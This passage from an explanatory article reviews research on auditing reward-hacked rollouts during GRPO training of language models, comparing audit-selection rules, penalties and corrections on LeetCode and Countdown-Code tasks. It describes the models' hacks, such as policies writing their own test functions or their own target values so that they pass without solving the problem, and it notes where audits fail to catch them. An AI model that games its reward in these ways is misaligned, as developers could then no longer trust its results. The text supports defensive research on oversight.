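Suppose a group contains four hacks and 12 failures, and the developer audits all four hacks. If the hacks then get the failure reward of 0.5, all 16 rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from the group. If they get −2.5 instead, every advantage changes sign, from +1.68 to −1.68 for each hack and from −0.56 to +0.56 for each failure. Li and colleagues call this reward the reflected penalty. It equals 2b − a, where a is the reward for a pass and b the reward for a failure, so it lies as far below the failure reward as a pass lies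 above it. Its break-even rate is always one half.

Reversing a lone hack changes its advantage by 7.5 for a single audit. In a group with 12 hacks and four failures, each audit buys a change of only 1.1. Li and colleagues therefore start with the groups that have the fewest passes:

1. Sort the groups by their number of accepted rollouts, leaving out those with none.
2. Audit every accepted rollout in the first group, then in the next, and so on.
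3. Stop after checking a fixed share of the step's accepted rollouts. If the next group is too big for the remaining budget, audit it with a probability that keeps the expected cost on budget.
4. Give each caught hack the reflected penalty, then compute the advantages.

They proved that this low-pass rule leaves hacks with the smallest possible total advantage among rules that audit whole groups, rely only on pass counts and use one fixed penalty. The proof requires that an audit never becomes more valuable as the pass count rises. This condition can fail once hacking has spread so far that most hacks are in groups where nearly everything passes.

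### Results on two coding tasks

Li and colleagues tested the rule on two tasks with known loopholes. In the first, a 4-billion-parameter model was given LeetCode programming problems. The reward model would run a test function that the policy had written, so the policy could pass without solving the problem. The strong check ran the real tests.

In the second task, Countdown-Code, a 3-billion-parameter model had to combine given numbers into an expression equal to a target. The model also wrote the target into its solution file, and its main hack was to write its expression's value there instead. The strong check used the original numbers and target.

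Training started from policies that already produced about 25% hacks and ran for 40 steps. On LeetCode, the rewards were 3.5, 0.5 and −2.5, and the budget was 33% of accepted rollouts. These are the results over three runs, except for the single run without audits:

| Audit rule | Hacks, last ten steps | Audits used |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 0 |
| Single accepted rollouts at random | 46–56% | about 2,650 |
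| Whole groups at random | 36–52% | 2,451–2,714 |
| Whole groups, fewest passes first | 0.0–0.2% | 1,314–1,385 |

The low-pass rule used half as many audits as the random rules because the audit budget is a share of accepted rollouts, and fewer rollouts were accepted as the hacks disappeared. The random rules did not discourage the hacks, which continued to be accepted and audited.

In the last ten steps, an average of 38.1% of rollouts were correct under the low-pass rule and 38.3% with random groups, so even a perfect estimate of the success rate could not have distinguished the two. Precision differed much more, at over 99% under the low-pass rule and about 46% with random groups. With random groups, nearly all the correct programs also defined their own tests, so rewarding them sustained the exploit.

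On Countdown-Code, a single run with random groups ended with a 50% hack rate, compared with 0.1% under the low-pass rule. The low-pass policy also solved 5.3 percentage points more of the held-out problems.

The penalty for caught hacks mattered as much as the choice of which groups to audit. In a LeetCode run that audited the eight groups with the lowest pass rates at every step but gave caught hacks only the failure reward, 46% of rollouts late in training were hacks. Changing the reward for a caught hack to −2.5 reduced this to 0.04%.

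### Where the break-even rate misleads

The break-even formula correctly predicts that random audits at a rate of 0.33 will fail, because the threshold is 0.5. It also predicts that the low-pass rule will fail. More LeetCode runs show errors in both directions:

| Audit rule | Penalty | Audit rate | Break-even rate | Hacks, last ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest passes first | −2.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1–0.3% |
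| Fewest passes first | −2.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 40–45% |
| Fewest passes first | −11.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 8%, and rising |
| Whole groups at random | −11.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | over 30% |

Part of the problem is that p is an average, and the low-pass rule always audits some groups and never audits others. It concentrates its audits where hacks are common and gain the most. At a budget of 0.2, this was enough to outweigh the reward that hacks earned in the groups it didn't audit, but at 0.1 the rule audited too few groups.

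The formula also overstates the effect of heavy penalties, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels much of their extra size, as it does with rescaled scores. If a group contains only hacks and failures and the developer catches every hack, any penalty below the failure reward produces the same advantages, whether it is −0.25 or −11.5. An audit can therefore reverse the push on the hacks but cannot make it stronger. If the developer audits such groups at random, the push averages to zero at an audit rate of one half, whatever the penalty. This explains how random group audits at a rate of 0.4 could fail with a penalty that is ample according to the formula. It also fits a single low-pass run in which a penalty of −0.25 removed hacking, although the formula gives a break-even rate of 0.8.

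Scaling the advantages after the division works. When Li and colleagues multiplied each audit's effect on the advantages by 3.1, late hacking fell to 0.04% with a budget of 0.1. That run used 456 audits, whereas an unscaled run with the same budget used 801 and hacking persisted.

For a better prediction, they took a fixed set of about 1,000 prompts and added up the advantages that the starting policy's hacks would receive under each audit rule. A negative total means the first update should push against hacks. The total's sign correctly predicted whether late hacking would end below 2% or above 10% in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 where they had recorded the prediction in advance. The other three of those 16 ended between the two limits.

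Li and colleagues did not compare this with a simpler predictor, but the break-even formula can serve as one. The sign correctly predicts the outcome of all 13 main LeetCode runs, including three that audited every accepted rollout. The formula correctly predicts ten and is wrong on the three low-pass runs.

The sign of the total was more informative than its size. In a test that started from a later checkpoint, a more flexible rule that could audit part of a group had a more negative total than the low-pass rule, but it ended with 48% hacks, compared with 31% for the low-pass rule. The prediction also requires many strong checks before training starts. One set of 1,000 Countdown-Code groups contained 5,250 accepted rollouts to check, while a whole low-pass run used about 1,400 audits.

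### The cost of unbiased corrections

The low-pass rule is biased because hacks in the groups it never audits keep their full reward. Inverse-probability weighting can make a partial audit match a full one on average. In Countdown-Code, where the rewards are 1.2, 0.2 and −0.8, if 28% of accepted rollouts are audited, the 2-point deduction for a caught hack is divided by 0.28, so its reward becomes 1.2 − 2 / 0.28, or −5.94.

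Dividing by the standard deviation also undermines this correction. The very large penalty for a caught hack falls on one rollout and lowers the group's mean, so any uncaught hacks in the group score above that mean. Late hacking was 19% in a run with the division and 0.8% in a run without it.

Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman (2026), in a blog post titled *Audit the group, not the patch*, correct the advantages instead. As Li and colleagues describe the method, it computes a group's advantages both with and without the audit verdicts:

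corrected advantage = unaudited advantage + (Z / q) × (audited advantage − unaudited advantage)

Here q is the probability of auditing the group, and Z is 1 if the audit takes place and 0 otherwise. In a group of four hacks and four failures, a hack's advantage is +0.94 without an audit and −0.94 with one. If q is 0.28, the corrected advantage is +0.94 in the 72% of cases without an audit and −5.75 in the 28% with one. These average to the −0.94 of a full audit, although each individual update is far from that value.

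Sakib and colleagues measured this kind of noise on stored attempts at software-engineering tasks, without training a policy. To reduce it, they favour groups with many passes, the opposite of the low-pass rule.

Li and colleagues then trained policies with both corrections. On Countdown-Code, weighted penalties without the division kept late hacking below 1%, and corrected advantages kept it at or below 2.2%. But in all three runs, the low-pass policies solved more held-out problems, beating weighted penalties by 6.1 to 11.8 points and corrected advantages by 8.0 to 11.5 points.

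Noise is the more likely cause of the loss. Bias towards the wrong target doesn't explain it, because a full audit, which both methods imitate on average, ended within about two points of the low-pass rule. In one run, auditing low-pass groups more often while keeping the correction unbiased recovered 6.8 points. On LeetCode, corrected advantages did not detectably reduce accuracy, but accuracy there barely changed even when hacking was widespread, so the test had little power.

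### Changing the update instead of the reward

Moya and colleagues, who proved that a training record alone cannot reveal hacks, also asked when partial audits are enough to remove them. Their method keeps the original rewards and adds a correction to the update:

1. Use the audited hacks to estimate which change in the policy's weights would make hacks more likely.
2. Remove the part of that change that would also alter the pass rate.
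3. Move the weights in the opposite direction.

Assuming that the reward model accepts every good rollout, the correction replaces hacks with good rollouts rather than failures, because it doesn't change the pass rate.

The developer does not have to audit every hack. The audited ones must resemble the rest closely enough that pushing against some pushes against all, and the correction must outweigh the pull of the ordinary reward. If both conditions hold throughout training, the share of accepted rollouts that are hacks, written h, has an upper limit at time t:

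h(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) × h(0) + D / (4λκ) × (1 − e^(−λκt))

λ is the strength of the correction, κ measures how effective its direction is, and D is a ceiling on the reward's pull towards hacks. The initial share dies away, but the limit settles at D / (4λκ) instead of zero while the pull continues. The proof assumes exact, continuous updates, which real training only approximates.

Moya and colleagues tested the method on a 0.5-billion-parameter model that had to replace six digits with pairs of digits. The reward model checked only the last pair, and every prompt contained a wrong answer with the right last pair, so the model could hack the reward by copying that answer. After 20 rounds of GRPO without the correction, the pass rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the success rate fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. With the correction, the success rate reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted rollout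 and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them. Skipping step 2 slightly raised the final success rate at every audit level but slowed early progress.

The result did not carry over to Countdown-Code. Li and colleagues found that the original method ruined their policy within one training step, so they adapted it to their optimiser. With the adapted method, hacking late in training reached 65%, or 15% when step 2 was left out. The adaptation loses the original guarantees, so this does not cleanly test the theory. The digit task also offered the same easy hack on every prompt, which probably made a few audited hacks unusually informative about the rest.

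### What longer runs might change

Forty steps is a short test, since some of the shortcuts described earlier took hundreds of steps to spread. One low-pass run, with a penalty of −11.5 and a budget of 0.1, looked successful around step 20, when its hack rate was 2%. The rate rose to 10% by the last five steps and to 45% within ten steps of continued training. Li and colleagues have not tested the low-pass rule in longer runs, on models above 4 billion parameters, or from the start of training, before hacking emerges.

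The rule might catch a new hack early on hard problems, because it audits a problem's only passing answer first. But a hack that first appears on easy problems, among many correct answers, could go unaudited for a long time.

Both tasks also had a strong check that was easy to run and assumed to be always right. If the strong check misses some kinds of errors, training will push the policy towards those errors. Rejecting correct answers would also do harm, because the low-pass rule concentrates on problems where correct answers are rare. If the strong check fails the only correct rollout in a group of 16, that rollout's advantage goes from +3.75 to −3.75.

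The audits have to continue because the reward model is still flawed. Even after the hacks had gone, the LeetCode runs needed about 32 audits per step to check a third of the accepted rollouts. A developer could retrain the reward model using the hacks caught early as examples, which might make later audits unnecessary.

### Auditing to correct and auditing to measure

Developers can't also use these audits to estimate the success rate if the low-pass rule selected them, because the rule chooses rollouts for the effect of correcting them. In the first five steps of one LeetCode run, 62.5% of the rule's audits found a hack, compared with 45.9% for random groups from a policy in a similar state. Using the rule's audits would therefore give an estimated precision of 37.5% instead of about 54%. If the reward model passed half of all rollouts and never rejected a good one, the estimated success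 rate would be 19% instead of 27%.

The developer cannot simply subtract a known bias, because the bias can change in size and even direction. In the LeetCode runs where caught hacks got only the failure reward, the share of hacks in groups with at least 12 passes rose from about half to over 80%. The lowest-pass groups then contained no more hacks than randomly chosen groups.

Weighting by inverse probability can't rescue the estimate either, because at each step the low-pass rule gives some groups no chance of an audit.

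Tax authorities face the same conflict between auditing the returns that will recover the most money and estimating how much tax goes unpaid overall. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) studied audit selection at the US Internal Revenue Service and found a method that could recover more revenue than current practice while keeping the overall estimate unbiased. Users of the method can choose how much precision in the estimate to give up for extra revenue.

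For a reward model, the developer could give every group a minimum audit probability and record it. The version of corrected advantages that favoured low-pass groups used a minimum of 0.1, so its audits could also have provided an unbiased, though noisy, estimate of precision. Estimating the success rate would still require auditing some rejected rollouts.

It is simpler to run separate random audits alongside the targeted ones. The low-pass runs on LeetCode used about 34 audits per step, so auditing ten more rollouts per step, chosen at random from all rollouts, would increase the number of audits by about 30%. The developer can also use the verdicts from the random sample to correct rewards without biasing the estimate, provided they analyse that sample separately from the targeted audits.
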